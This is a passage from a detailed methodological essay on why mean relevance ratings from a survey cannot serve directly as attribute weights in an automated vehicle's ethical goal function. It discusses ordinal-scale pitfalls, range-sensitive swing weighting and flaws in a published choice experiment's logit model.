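In an invented example, underlying concern about one attribute averages 4.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and concern about another averages 4.7 with a standard deviation of 2. If both are normally distributed and the thresholds between ratings lie at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, the mean ratings are about 4.5 and 4.1. The attribute that arouses more concern gets the lower mean rating because the scale can't register very high concern above its top rating, while low concern still pulls the mean down. Liddell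 and Kruschke also found that averaging several ordinal questions doesn't fix such errors. The teaching slides *Ordinal Models* include a film-ratings example in which a standard comparison of means and an ordinal model disagree about which film viewers preferred.

Liddell and Kruschke recommend ordered-response models, which estimate the thresholds instead of assuming them. In an ordered probit model, the underlying opinions follow a normal distribution. If 20 per cent of people answer 1 and another 10 per cent answer 2, the model places the lowest two thresholds at the points with 20 and 30 per cent of the distribution below them. Such a model can also estimate a separate mean and spread for each attribute while using the same thresholds for all of them.

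Few researchers use these models. Syiem and Velloso reviewed 94 papers from a 2024 conference on human–computer interaction and counted ten analyses that used them, compared with 155 t-tests and analyses of variance, which rely on means. Each relevance rating is the answer to a single question, and Syiem and Velloso note that scholars largely agree such answers should not be treated as an interval scale, though they still dispute whether a total over many questions can be.

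However, ordered-response models assume that the underlying values follow a bell curve, and Bond and Lang (2019) showed in *The sad truth about happiness scales* that this assumption can determine the result. When two groups differ in spread as well as in mean, stretching one end of the underlying scale can reverse which group has the higher mean, and the stretched scale fits the survey answers equally well. They reversed standard results in nine areas of happiness research this way.

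One of the nine is the finding that Americans have not become happier as the country has grown richer. In the empirical appendix, Bond and Lang (2018) found that if happiness follows a bell curve, its average fell slightly as national income rose, but its spread narrowed too. If the happiness scale is stretched so that differences among the unhappy count for more than differences among the happy, the narrower spread raises the average, and with enough stretching, average happiness rises with income. We can't tell from the survey answers which scale is right. The standard deviations of the relevance ratings for the ten attributes range from 0.77 to 1.61 in critical scenarios, so an ordered probit analysis of the ratings could face the same difficulty.

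Bond and Lang's condition for a secure ranking is also stricter than dominance, because two people who both answer 4 may feel differently, and recoding the five categories would not reveal that difference.

### How unequal the steps are

Researchers replying to Bond and Lang mostly accept that reversals are possible and ask how strange the scale would have to be to produce one. In *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, Kaiser and Vendrik (2020) traced reversals to factors whose effects differ between happy and unhappy people. They judged reversals impossible or implausible for almost all the variables of interest.

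Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, measured the steps between response categories. In the version revised in June 2026, 1,127 people in the United States and the United Kingdom rated their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, then moved sliders to show how far apart they had assumed the categories were. The researchers scored unevenness as the standard deviation of the steps divided by its largest possible value, so 0 means equal steps and 1 means a single step covers the whole range.

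The researchers' preferred estimate of the average was 0.17. About 36 per cent of people said they had meant the steps to be equal, and hardly anyone scored above 0.5. Other methods gave broadly similar results. In one, people rated their own height from 0 to 10 and then stated it, so the researchers could compare each category with actual heights.

On this measure, changing the top code from 5 to 8 in the three-person example scores 0.43, far more than is typical. But by Kaiser and Lepinteur's formula, the mildest recoding that removes the difference between X and Y scores only 0.11, with steps of about 0.89, 0.74, 1.19 and 1.19. Moral responsibility and fair innings become equal at about 0.07, with steps that grow from 0.85 to 1.15. By contrast, no recoding below 0.40 could close the gap between physical harm (4.61) and legality (2.42), however the answers were distributed. Ordinary unevenness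 in the steps could therefore reorder the middle of the survey's ranking, but it is very unlikely to put legality above physical harm.

Published research shows the same division between large and small differences. Kaiser and Lepinteur recalculated 28,522 estimates from 73 papers on wellbeing. About 60 per cent of the estimates could change sign under some order-preserving recoding, and about 25 per cent could do so under a recoding of typical unevenness. Almost none of the estimates that were significant at the 5 per cent level and on which the papers based their conclusions changed sign under typical unevenness. Relative sizes, such as how much income would offset the effect of unemployment, were much less stable.

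The relative sizes of differences in ratings matter for a goal function. From non-critical to critical scenarios, the mean rating for preservation of the car fell by 1.79 and the mean for physical harm rose by 0.70. Whether concern about the car changed more than twice as much as concern about physical harm depends on how the steps in the middle of the scale compare with the step from 4 to 5.

The relevance scale may encourage people to space their answers evenly, because it has verbal labels at its two ends and evenly spaced numbers between them. Kaiser and Lepinteur cite experiments in which people judged numbers within a fixed range roughly in proportion to their size. This defence of averaging is stronger for relevance ratings than for happiness questions with answers such as "very", "pretty" and "not too happy". But people may space a scale less evenly when they rate something as unfamiliar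 as fair innings than when they rate their life satisfaction.

Crowding at the ends of the scale is a separate concern. *Are Caption Metrics Broken?* (2026), a study of viewers' ratings of captions, expected linear and ordinal models to agree on ratings of quality because fewer than 21 per cent of answers fell in either end category. For physical harm in critical scenarios, by contrast, a mean of 4.61 implies that at least 61 per cent of respondents chose 5, the top rating, so the scale can't show how far their concern exceeded it.

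### When one person's 4 is another's 5

Recoding changes the steps for everyone at once, but people may also use the same scale differently. One respondent might reserve 5 for matters that should override everything else, while another gives it to anything important. Bond and Lang explain that with three answer categories, researchers can't tell whether men are happier than women or have a lower standard for calling themselves happy. With four or more categories, Bond and Lang could fix the lowest two thresholds for each group and test whether the others matched, provided the underlying distribution was normal or lognormal. They rejected equal thresholds in every case they could test.

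Because the campus survey asked the same people about every attribute, someone who gives high numbers throughout raises all the means by roughly the same amount and hardly affects their order. Someone who uses the whole scale has more influence on the order. If one person rates physical harm 5 and legality 1, while two others rate physical harm 3 and legality 4, physical harm has the higher mean, 3.67 against 3, although two of the three rated legality higher.

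Kaiser and Lepinteur found that differences in how people space the categories were largely unrelated to age, income and other characteristics, which suggests that many of these differences cancel out in a large sample. But their sliders had fixed ends, so the task could not show whether someone's whole scale sat higher than other people's or covered a narrower range of feeling. Comparing groups that differ in these ways, such as two countries or two generations, would be riskier than comparing attributes rated by the same people.

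Researchers could standardize each respondent's ratings by subtracting that person's average and dividing by that person's standard deviation. This would stop people who habitually use extreme numbers from dominating the result. It would also reduce the influence of people who use extreme numbers because they feel strongly, and researchers can't tell the two groups apart from the ratings alone.

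## Why a relevance rating is not a weight

Even if the steps on the relevance scale were equal and everyone used it in the same way, a mean rating would not be a weight. Multi-attribute utility theory, whose standard version Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in a 1976 textbook, is the branch of decision analysis that compares options differing in several respects. In this theory, an attribute's weight applies only to a stated range of that attribute. "Harm matters more than delay" has no numerical meaning until someone says how much harm and how much delay. A passenger might accept an hour's delay to spare a stranger a broken leg, but not a small bruise.

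### Weights and ranges

In the additive formula, each attribute's score runs from 0 at the worst level to 1 at the best, so the weight is the value of moving that attribute from worst to best. If the score is linear, a one-unit improvement is worth wᵢ/Rᵢ, where Rᵢ is the length of the range in the attribute's units, such as minutes or euros.

Suppose the harm scale runs from a minor injury to none and has a weight of 0.9, while the delay scale runs from ten minutes to none and has a weight of 0.1. Each minute saved adds 0.01 to the total, so avoiding the injury is worth 90 minutes. If engineers extend the delay scale to 60 minutes and keep the same weights, avoiding the injury becomes worth 540 minutes, although nobody has changed their mind about injuries or delays. To keep it at 90 minutes, the engineers would have to multiply the delay weight by six and rescale both weights to add up to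 1, which gives 0.6 for harm and 0.4 for delay.

Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, gives the general rule that, for straight-line scores, an attribute's weight should be multiplied by r/R if its range shrinks from R to r. In Monat's example of ignoring this rule, a car buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The three cars under consideration cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. If the analyst gives the cheapest car 10 for price and the most expensive 0, the cheapest wins easily, even though it saves the buyer at most $200 and neither of the other cars is worse in any other respect.

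Parnell and Trainor (2009) report that many analysts unfamiliar with the mathematics make the mistake of setting weights by importance alone. A vehicle's software could repeat this mistake at every junction if it set the ends of each scale to the best and worst manoeuvres available at that moment. The same weight for legality would then apply to a dangerous offence in one street and to a wheel over a white line in the next. Scales with fixed ends avoid this problem, but the people who supply the weights need to know where those ends are.

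The campus survey asked respondents to rate the relevance of each attribute without giving its range, so one person who rated legality 2 may have been thinking of a car that crosses a white line, and another of a car that drives through a red light. The ratings therefore can't simply be used as weights, even though Gros and colleagues describe each weight in their formula as "indicating the relevance of the attribute".

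The range of possible outcomes may also explain the survey's main result, that respondents rated physical harm higher in critical scenarios. Gros and colleagues took this as a sign that the weight of harm might have to change with the situation. On a fixed scale from death to no injury, the manoeuvres open to a car differ by a small part of the range in ordinary driving, but may differ by nearly all of it in an emergency. A goal function with a constant weight would therefore already give harm more influence in emergencies. If respondents were reacting to the greater harm at stake, raising the weight as well would count the same difference twice.

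### How people respond to a change of range

Decision researchers have studied since the 1970s whether people consider the stakes when they judge importance. The usual experiment varies the range of an attribute and compares the change in people's weights with the change that the r/R rule prescribes. In one early study that Monat describes, college students judged other students' performance from their mid-term and final exam marks, and the reported range of marks had no effect on the weights. *Are importance weights sensitive to the range of alternatives in multiattribute utility measurement?* (Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt, 1978) reports two experiments in which, by Monat's account, the range had a negligible effect.

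Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, tested two methods, asking directly for ratios of importance and estimating the weights by regression. People adjusted their weights too little with both methods, though the regression weights came closer to the full adjustment. Von Nitzsch and Weber scored the adjustment from 0 (none) to 1 (full), and Monat gives their results as 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34.

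Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared three ways of asking in two experiments. Monat reports these values of the index:

| Method | What people judge | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Direct importance | How important each attribute is | 0.12 |
| Swing weighting | How much a move from worst to best matters on each attribute | 0.62 |
| Trade-off questions | How much of one attribute they would give up for another | 0.63 to 0.78 |

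Fischer's explanation was that weights follow the range more closely when the task makes people compare amounts of one attribute with amounts of another. The relevance question in the campus survey required no such comparison, since a respondent could rate legality without thinking about physical harm. The question therefore most resembles the method with the lowest index.

Other results are more mixed. In a 1990 study, graduate students choosing between apartments adjusted their weights when the range of rents changed, but the study did not establish whether they adjusted them enough. In 1991, Jane Beattie and Jonathan Baron found no sensitivity to the range in five of their six experiments. The range had a substantial effect in the sixth, where people rated candidates on invented scales of leadership and interpersonal skill that they could not connect with anything they knew. Perhaps people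 judge a familiar attribute against a range they already have in mind, and use the range they are shown only when they have no other.

Drawing attention to the range doesn't seem to be enough to make people adjust their weights properly. Aubert, Lienert and von Helversen (2022), in *Data for: Gamified environmental multi-criteria decision analysis*, built a game that made the ranges prominent and compared it with an ordinary version of the task. Their 174 participants learned about the objectives in both versions but did not adjust their weights sufficiently in either.

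A relevance rating is therefore hard to convert into a weight. If respondents ignored the range, their ratings express what two researchers quoted by Monat called "general values or attitudes toward the criteria, not specific tradeoffs among them". If they fully accounted for the range, their ratings apply only to the amounts of harm or delay they imagined. The experiments suggest that people partly account for the range, but the campus survey cannot show how much its respondents did.

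Monat draws a different lesson from the same experiments. If people hold stable views about importance and are reluctant to change them, analysts should stop asking them to. Instead, analysts should ask each person which level of an attribute deserves a 0 and which a 10, score the options on that fixed scale, and use plain importance weights. Monat tried this with 42 graduate students and staff at an American university, who chose between three cars with almost identical prices. All of them ended up with the car that was better in every respect except price, and all ranked the other two in the order Monat considered correct. With swing weights and a scale running from the worst to the best of the three cars on each attribute, 14 per cent ranked those two in the opposite order.

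Monat chose cases in which stretched scales were likely to fail, so the experiment doesn't show that importance weights are better in general. The method also depends on asking people for the ends of the scale, and the price they would score 0 ranged from $22,000 to $60,000. Two people who both gave price a weight of 0.5 could therefore value a saving of $1,000 quite differently. People rating relevance would also have to give the ends of the scale before this defence could apply to their ratings.

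### Three sets of weights from the same ratings

Suppose a developer ignores the problem and turns the survey's ratings into weights, for example with five attributes from the critical scenarios: physical harm (4.61), psychological harm (3.69), moral responsibility (3.11), fair innings (3.08) and legality (2.42). The most obvious method is to divide each rating by the sum of all five, 16.91.

A more cautious developer might trust only the order of the ratings and use rank-order-centroid weights. With n attributes, the attribute in place k gets

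wₖ = (1/n) · (1/k + 1/(k+1) + … + 1/n)

The formula averages all the sets of weights that are consistent with the ranking. With three attributes, these sets form a triangle with corners at (1, 0, 0), (½, ½, 0) and (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). Their average is the centre of the triangle, which is also the average of its corners, about (0.61, 0.28, 0.11). Llamazares, an economist who studies voting rules based on rankings, describes the general case with the same geometry.

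Suppose the car can choose between two manoeuvres. Option A is better on physical harm by 0.4 of that attribute's range, option B is better on legality by its full range, and they are otherwise equal. A's advantage is 0.4 times the weight for physical harm, and B's advantage is the whole weight for legality.

| | Ratings divided by their sum | Ratings minus 1, divided by their sum | Rank-order centroid |
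|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Psychological harm | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Moral responsibility | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Fair innings | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Legality | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| A's advantage | 0.109 | 0.121 | 0.183 |
| B's advantage | 0.143 | 0.119 | 0.040 |
| Choice | B | A | A |

The first and third sets of weights come from the same hundred people's answers, but the car obeys the law with the first and reduces the injury with the third.

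The middle column shows that the choice can change even without a new method. The relevance scale starts at 1, which means "not at all", so the first method would give legality a weight of about 0.06 even if every respondent rated it 1. Subtracting 1 from each rating removes that weight and narrowly reverses the decision. Equal steps between the ratings would not settle which version is right, because dividing one rating by another also requires a true zero. Putting the zero at "not at all" is sensible, but it doesn't establish that a rating of 5 expresses twice as much concern as a rating of 3.

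The centroid weights give moral responsibility about 1.7 times the weight of fair innings because its mean rating is 0.03 higher. They also depend on how many minor attributes are on the list. Legality has about 9 per cent of the weight of physical harm among these five attributes, but 22 per cent among all ten in the survey, where four attributes rank below it.

Formulas of this kind work fairly well for their intended purpose. Barron and Barrett (1996), in *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights*, tested three and found them all surprisingly good at picking the best option, with the centroid formula the most accurate. Burk and Nehring (2023), in *An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis*, compared eight methods with weights people had given in real decisions and found that a formula other than the centroid came closest.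 But Burk and Nehring treat these formulas as substitutes for swing weights, so the ranking has to be of moves from each attribute's worst level to its best. A ranking of attributes by relevance doesn't meet this requirement because it has no ranges attached.

### Questions that do yield weights

Swing weighting includes each attribute's range in the question. Monat describes the steps, following a textbook by Paul Goodwin and George Wright. The respondent imagines an option with every attribute at its worst level and chooses which attribute to raise to its best level first. This improvement, called a swing, scores 100. The respondent then ranks the other swings and scores each relative to the first, and the analyst divides every score by the total.

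For the cyclist in the narrow street, the worst manoeuvre might involve a severe injury, a serious traffic offence and €5,000 of damage to the car. Suppose a respondent would remove the injury first, and scores that at 100, removing the offence at 30 and removing the repair bill at 5. The weights are then 0.74, 0.22 and 0.04. If the worst injury were a bruise, the same person might remove the offence first, and the weights would change.

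Trade-off questions go further and ask for an exchange rate. In the example with options A and B, a researcher would vary A's advantage on physical harm until the respondent found the two equally good. If that happened at a fraction x of the range, then

w(legality) = x · w(physical harm)

Four such questions are enough to determine the weights of five attributes, because the weights must add up to 1. The three columns of the table imply values for x of 0.52, 0.39 and 0.09, so the respondent's answer to this one question would show which column, if any, matched their view. The researcher would also have to establish what counts as halfway between no injury and death, since a broken leg might not.

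These methods have weaknesses too. In Fischer's experiments, neither swing weights nor trade-off weights adjusted fully to the range, and trade-off questions gave the most important attribute more weight than the other two methods did. Switching from swing weighting to trade-off questions might therefore increase the weight a car gives to injury, even if public opinion had not changed. The questions are also harder to answer. In Monat's car experiment, 67 per cent of participants preferred importance weighting to swing weighting, often because they found it less confusing. Beattie and Baron observed that people had considerable difficulty with trade-offs, and speculated that weights which stay the same in every context have a moral basis. A respondent who thinks that no amount of lawful driving can compensate for an injury will reject the question, which raises the separate issue of whether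 the attributes may be added at all.

### A utility model for automated driving

*Modeling Ethical and Operational Preferences in Automated Driving Systems* (Caballero, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2022) applies multi-attribute utility theory to automated vehicles. Its model contains a tree of objectives, ways to measure each one, and utility functions that combine the measurements. The objectives include fuel consumption, trip duration, passenger comfort, injuries and deaths inside and outside the vehicle, damage to infrastructure and the manufacturer's reputation. According to *Matemáticas y vehículos autónomos* (Ríos Insua and Naveiro, 2023), the objectives came from a review of transport research, and an outside panel of experts checked them.

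Most of these objectives have a natural unit, such as minutes, euros or the number of people injured, so a developer can state a range for each. Ríos Insua and Naveiro say that a formal elicitation procedure should supply the weights. In their example, though, which *Towards Acceptance of Automated Driving Systems* (Jamson, Risvas and colleagues, 2021) also presents, a regulator finds suitable weights by simulation. The regulator limits injuries to 1.4 and deaths to 0.25 over a fixed distance, applying each limit to the mean plus two standard deviations, and then simulates driving with different weights for trip duration, safety inside the vehicle and safety outside it.

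When inside safety has a weight of 0.1, the simulated vehicle breaks the limits if trip duration has a weight of 0.2 or more. A weight of 0.1 for trip duration is acceptable, which leaves 0.8 for outside safety, and the regulator adopts these weights as a standard. A manufacturer then raises inside safety to 0.7 to attract buyers, which makes people outside the car less safe. In the simulation, the vehicle breaks the limits with the manufacturer's weights, and Jamson and colleagues suggest that the manufacturer could reasonably be liable after a crash.

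With this approach, the regulator judges the weights by their consequences and doesn't need to know what 0.8 means in the abstract. This narrows the choice but doesn't settle it, because several combinations of weights may satisfy the same limits. Interpreting the weights morally still requires knowing the range of each scale. Ríos Insua and Naveiro describe equal weights for the safety of the vehicle's own passengers and of people in other vehicles as an egalitarian position. That holds only if the two scales cover the same number of injuries. If the passengers' scale ran from zero to four injuries and the other scale from zero to twenty, equal weights in an additive formula would make each injury inside the car count five times as much as one outside.

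### What the Utrecht group did with the ratings

Gros and colleagues at Utrecht and TNO used the ratings to shortlist attributes for their choice experiment, not as final weights. In that experiment, they did state each attribute's range, dividing it into four levels. Physical harm, for example, ran from no harm through minor and severe injury to death.

A shortlist still sets some weights, because it gives every attribute left off it a weight of zero. Gros and colleagues left out perceived vulnerability although it had the third-highest score in critical scenarios, perhaps because it scored much lower in some individual scenarios or because they were removing attributes that respondents found ambiguous. They also dropped arrival time, which they had earlier wanted to keep. Its low rating may show that respondents care little about delay, or only that they pictured a delay of a few seconds.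 In the second case, the ratings give no reason to ignore a delay of half an hour.

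## Estimating weights from forced choices

In the choice experiment by Gros and colleagues, participants chose between two actions open to the car, each with stated levels of six attributes, including harm and lawbreaking. The researchers inferred the weight of legality from how often participants accepted an offence to gain something else, without asking them how important legality was. They see this as an advantage over ratings, because people often struggle to describe their own preferences. They also concede that the choices are hypothetical, and that people who face complicated options may fall back on a rule of thumb, which the analysis would then record as a preference.

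### Thirty choice sets

Eighty-nine people took part, mostly students aged 18 to 24. The researchers excluded two of them after checks for inattention, one of which offered an action that was better on every attribute. The remaining 87 compared actions using these levels:

| Attribute | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | None | Minor injury | Severe injury | Death |
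| Psychological harm | None | Low distress | Moderate distress | Severe trauma |
| Victim's moral responsibility | Full | Partial | None | None (pushed) |
| Fair innings (victim's age) | Over 80 | 50 to 70 | 20 to 49 | Child |
| Legality of the car's action | Legal | Briefly enters a bus lane | Speeds on a residential street | Runs a red light |
| Environmental harm | Minimal | Low | Moderate | High |

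Design software generated 30 choice sets, 12 critical and 18 non-critical, and each participant answered 24 of them, chosen at random. Every set offered a third option, in which the car took no action. This option had no attributes, so people who picked it were in effect refusing to choose, although a real car that takes no action may still hit someone. People picked it only 3.4 per cent of the time.

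The critical sets offered only severe injury or death, and the non-critical sets only no injury or a minor one. Gros and colleagues separated the two groups because they expected people to avoid the greater harm every time, which would have revealed nothing about the other attributes. A separate rule handles choices between the groups. The researchers also limited psychological harm in critical sets to its two worst levels, because people in a ten-person pilot found it incoherent that a victim could die or be severely injured with little distress.

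### The multinomial logit model

Gros and colleagues analysed the choices with a multinomial logit model, which turns scores into probabilities. An action's score, V, is a constant plus one coefficient for each of its six levels:

V(A) = constant + β(physical harm in A) + β(psychological harm in A) + … + β(environmental harm in A)

The no-choice option, N, has only a constant. The probability that someone picks A is

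P(A) = exp(V(A)) / [exp(V(A)) + exp(V(B)) + exp(V(N))]

where exp(V) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power V. Behind the formula is the assumption that people pick the option with the highest utility, but that each option's utility includes a random part that the researcher can't observe. Software searches for the coefficients that make the observed choices most probable.

Only differences between scores affect the choice between two actions. If A scores d more than B, the odds that someone picks A rather than B are exp(d) to 1. In critical choices, the coefficient is 0.45 for severe injury and −0.70 for death, so an action that causes a severe injury scores 1.15 more than an otherwise identical action that kills. The odds are therefore about 3.2 to 1, and the model predicts that 76 per cent of people would choose the injury. The positive coefficient doesn't mean that people liked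 severe injuries.

The difference between an attribute's highest and lowest coefficients serves as a swing weight because it measures the value of moving between stated levels, which the relevance ratings could not do.

### The coefficients

The next two tables give the published coefficients, the gap between the highest and lowest in each row, and the mean relevance rating from the campus survey. The first covers critical choices:

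| Attribute | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Gap | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | – | – | 0.45 | −0.70 | 1.15 | 4.61 |
| Psychological harm | – | – | −0.99 | −1.54 | 0.55 | 3.69 |
| Moral responsibility | 0.00 | −1.40 | −1.89 | −1.47 | 1.89 | 3.11 |
| Fair innings | 0.00 | −0.33 | −1.77 | −1.30 | 1.77 | 3.08 |
| Legality | 0.00 | −1.71 | −1.24 | −1.87 | 1.87 | 2.42 |
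| Environmental harm | 0.00 | 0.49 | −0.41 | −0.60 | 1.09 | – |

The second covers non-critical choices:

| Attribute | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Gap | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 1.09 | −0.03 | – | – | 1.12 | 3.91 |
| Psychological harm | 0.02 | −0.19 | −0.53 | −1.99 | 2.01 | 2.81 |
| Moral responsibility | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.72 | −0.91 | 0.68 | 2.89 |
| Fair innings | −0.48 | −0.29 | −0.63 | −0.80 | 0.51 | 2.59 |
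| Legality | 0.02 | −0.58 | −0.65 | −0.99 | 1.01 | 3.07 |
| Environmental harm | −0.34 | −0.32 | −0.54 | −1.00 | 0.68 | – |

In ordinary driving, the coefficients mostly fall as the levels get worse. The coefficients for critical situations follow this pattern less consistently. Briefly entering a bus lane counts against an action more than speeding on a residential street does, and harming someone aged 20 to 49 counts against it more than harming a child does.

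Gros and colleagues compare coefficients directly between the two models. Harming someone with no responsibility for the danger has a coefficient of −1.89 in critical choices and −0.72 in non-critical ones, so they conclude that responsibility matters more when lives are at stake. But logit coefficients depend on how random people's choices are as well as on what people value, and all of them shrink when choices are more erratic, so a difference in randomness could also produce this gap. *Should it stay, or swerve?*, a Swedish choice experiment on self-driving cars by Habla, Kataria and colleagues (2024), avoids this problem by comparing ratios of coefficients, in which the randomness cancels out. Measured relative to a severe traffic violation, the step from full responsibility to none is worth 1.0 violations in critical choices and 0.5 in non-critical ones. Gros and colleagues' conclusion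 therefore still holds, at least for the importance of responsibility relative to legality.

### Why the choices seem to contradict the ratings

Respondents to the campus survey rated physical harm far above legality in critical scenarios, but in the critical choices the gap is 1.15 for physical harm and 1.87 for legality. Physical and psychological harm, the two highest-rated attributes, have smaller gaps than the other three rated attributes.

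Much of this comes from the restricted range of harm. Legality ran from a lawful manoeuvre to running a red light, while physical harm ran only from severe injury to death, so the table compares the whole legality scale with part of the harm scale. A wider range can produce a much larger gap. For psychological harm, the gap was 0.55 in critical choices, where it had two levels, and 2.01 in non-critical choices, where it had four. If physical harm had run from no injury to death, its gap would probably have been the largest by far, but the data can't show how large because no participant had to choose between a minor injury and a severe one.

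The comparison is still relevant despite the restriction, because a car that used these coefficients would also have to choose between severe injury and death. Suppose a car can either stay within the law and kill someone, or briefly enter a bus lane and severely injure the same person. With everything else equal, the lawful death scores −0.70 and the injury scores 0.45 − 1.71 = −1.26, so the car would stay within the law and kill the person.

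Participants are unlikely to have wanted this. When Gros and colleagues asked which attributes a car should always take into account, every participant chose physical harm, and only 13 per cent chose legality. Asked which attributes the car should never consider, 21 per cent named legality. In their written explanations, participants cited physical harm most often and seldom mentioned legality. Gros and colleagues suggest that people set legal norms aside in favour of their moral intuitions when trade-offs are difficult, but the critical coefficients indicate the opposite. The standard errors on the legality coefficients are large, between 0.26 and 0.41, and the design of the experiment gives further reason to doubt them.

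### More coefficients than the choices could settle

The critical model has 23 parameters and the non-critical model has 25. These totals equal three constants plus one coefficient for every level shown, which is more than any set of choices could determine. For example, adding 1 to all four legality coefficients and subtracting 1 from the constants for A and B would leave every predicted probability unchanged. Analysts normally avoid this by fixing one level of each attribute at zero and measuring the others from it. Gros and colleagues describe the first level as such a baseline, but the zeros in their critical results have standard errors of up to 0.53, which a fixed value would not have. In the non-critical results, no level is fixed at zero.

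The lack of a baseline affects how to read the significance tests, which check whether a coefficient differs from zero. In non-critical choices, harming someone over 80 has a coefficient of −0.48, which Gros and colleagues report as a significant penalty. But only the difference between that coefficient and another level's has meaning. The coefficient for harming a child is 0.32 lower, and a car could use that difference.

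Even without the redundancy, there would be too little data. In the critical model, the choice between A and B depends on 15 separate quantities: one for the difference between the constants, one each for physical and psychological harm, and three for each of the four remaining attributes. The experiment had only 12 critical choice sets, and 12 comparisons between A and B can't determine 15 unknowns, however many people answer them. The remaining information has to come from how often people refused to choose, and they refused in only 72 of the 2,088 critical and non-critical choices. This may be why a bus lane appears worse than speeding.

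Gros and colleagues noticed symptoms of these problems. They found correlations above 0.8 in absolute value in 13 pairs of critical coefficients and 30 pairs of non-critical ones. When two estimates are strongly correlated, the data can't cleanly separate their effects. The researchers treat these correlations in two incompatible ways. They first read them as evidence of how people think, taking a correlation of 0.93 between moderate and severe traffic violations, for example, as a sign of "a coherent mental grouping of legal breaches". Later, when they turn to prediction, they treat the correlations as a statistical fault and remove parameters.

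These are correlations between estimates, which depend on the choice sets and on how the researchers coded the levels, so the second reading is mistaken. The researchers say that one odd correlation, 0.76 between victims of external factors and moderate environmental damage, may be an artefact of the scenarios.

The correlations between the estimates help show which differences between levels the experiment measured well. In critical choices, the coefficients for moderate and severe violations differ by 0.63, with a standard error of only about 0.12 because the two estimates are positively correlated. The estimates for moderate distress and severe trauma have a correlation of −0.95, which makes the difference between them less certain, although Gros and colleagues take it as a sign that participants clearly distinguished the levels. These coefficients differ by 0.55 with a standard error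 of about 0.38, so the critical choices don't reliably show that people minded severe trauma more than moderate distress, even though both coefficients are individually significant.

To reduce the correlations, Gros and colleagues cut each model to about 14 parameters. In the critical model, they dropped or merged the coefficients for full responsibility, victims aged 50 to 70 or over 80, moderate traffic violations and low environmental damage. They don't specify which they dropped and which they merged. Speeding on a residential street would score the same as driving lawfully if they dropped the coefficient for moderate violations, but the same as running a red light if they merged it with the one for severe violations. The published tables contain the coefficients of the larger models, while the reported predictive accuracy is for the smaller ones.

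### How well the model predicts

The models correctly predicted 63.8 per cent of the choices between A and B, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Gros and colleagues obtained this figure by five-fold cross-validation, in which they divided the choices into five parts, fitted the models to four and predicted the fifth, then repeated this until each part had been the test. Accuracy ranged from 57.5 to 66.6 per cent. With about 2,000 choices tested, luck can't explain a result so far above 50 per cent, so the attributes do help predict what people choose.

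But guessing is a weak baseline. A simple rule would be a more informative one, such as picking the action with less physical harm and tossing a coin when the harms are equal, but the paper reports no such comparison. The test was also easier than the task a car would face. The five parts contained 417 or 418 choices each, neither of which is a multiple of 24, so the researchers must have split the data by choice rather than by participant. The models had therefore been fitted to other answers from most of the same people, and to other people's answers to the same 30 choice sets. A car on the road would meet combinations of harm, age and legality that nobody in the experiment had judged.

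Gros and colleagues also report accuracies of 69 to 70 per cent for early, middle and late questions, as evidence that participants did not tire. These figures are higher than the cross-validated ones, probably because the model was tested on choices it had been fitted to. The abstract describes the attribute weights as stable across the five parts, but the paper gives only the accuracy for each part, and quite different weights can produce similar accuracies.

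The other measure of fit is McFadden's rho-squared, which compares the model's log-likelihood with that of a simpler model:

ρ² = 1 − (log-likelihood of the model) / (log-likelihood of the simpler model)

A log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the observed choices, so values closer to zero are better. The model's log-likelihood for the 837 critical choices is −523.92. The simpler model assigns A, B and no-choice a probability of one third each, so its log-likelihood is 837 × ln(1/3), or about −919.5. One minus the ratio of the first log-likelihood to the second is 0.43, which Gros and colleagues call a strong fit. The same calculation for non-critical choices gives 0.46.

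Much of that fit comes from the fact that people rarely picked no-choice. A model that used only this fact, and split the remaining probability equally between A and B, would reach a rho-squared of about 0.26 without using any attribute. Measured against this baseline, the rho-squared of the full models falls to about 0.24 for critical choices and 0.28 for non-critical ones, if no-choice was equally rare in both. These values are respectable for a choice model, but they measure fit to the same data used to estimate the models.

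Gros and colleagues regard 63.8 per cent as encouraging for a deliberately simple model. Some of the error is unavoidable for any model that gives everyone the same weights. If people split 60 to 40 over a pair of actions, such a model can at best predict the majority's choice and be wrong about the other 40 per cent. Participants often disagreed, with an agreement score of only 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

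### Why vulnerability was left out

The experiment has no attribute for perceived vulnerability. Gros and colleagues write that they used the five attributes that earlier respondents had consistently ranked as most relevant, plus environmental harm. The earlier results don't support that description. In critical scenarios, vulnerability ranked third in the campus survey, ahead of three attributes that the researchers kept, and third with both drawings and animations when they compared the two. In the campus survey's non-critical scenarios, it ranked above every attribute they kept except physical harm.

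The paper defines vulnerability in its list of attributes and then omits it without giving a specific reason. The abstract of Gros's thesis describes the choice experiment as converting "the validated attributes" into a goal function and doesn't mention the omission. The reasons may have been practical, since vulnerability is hard to divide into four ordered levels, and a design that varied it separately from age would have had to include children no more vulnerable than adults.

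The omission makes the coefficients for fair innings harder to interpret. The levels of that attribute are ages, and the last one is a child. A participant who spared the child because children are less able to jump out of the way would have increased the apparent weight of fair innings. The rating survey had separate questions for the two attributes to avoid this confusion. The function also cannot account for a pedestrian's wheelchair, which respondents to the rating survey thought relevant.

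Only 19 per cent of participants agreed that the six attributes completely defined the car's decision, while 48 per cent answered "maybe" and 33 per cent said no. Many of their suggestions concerned attributes that the researchers had removed for simplicity, such as damage to the car or harm to its occupants.

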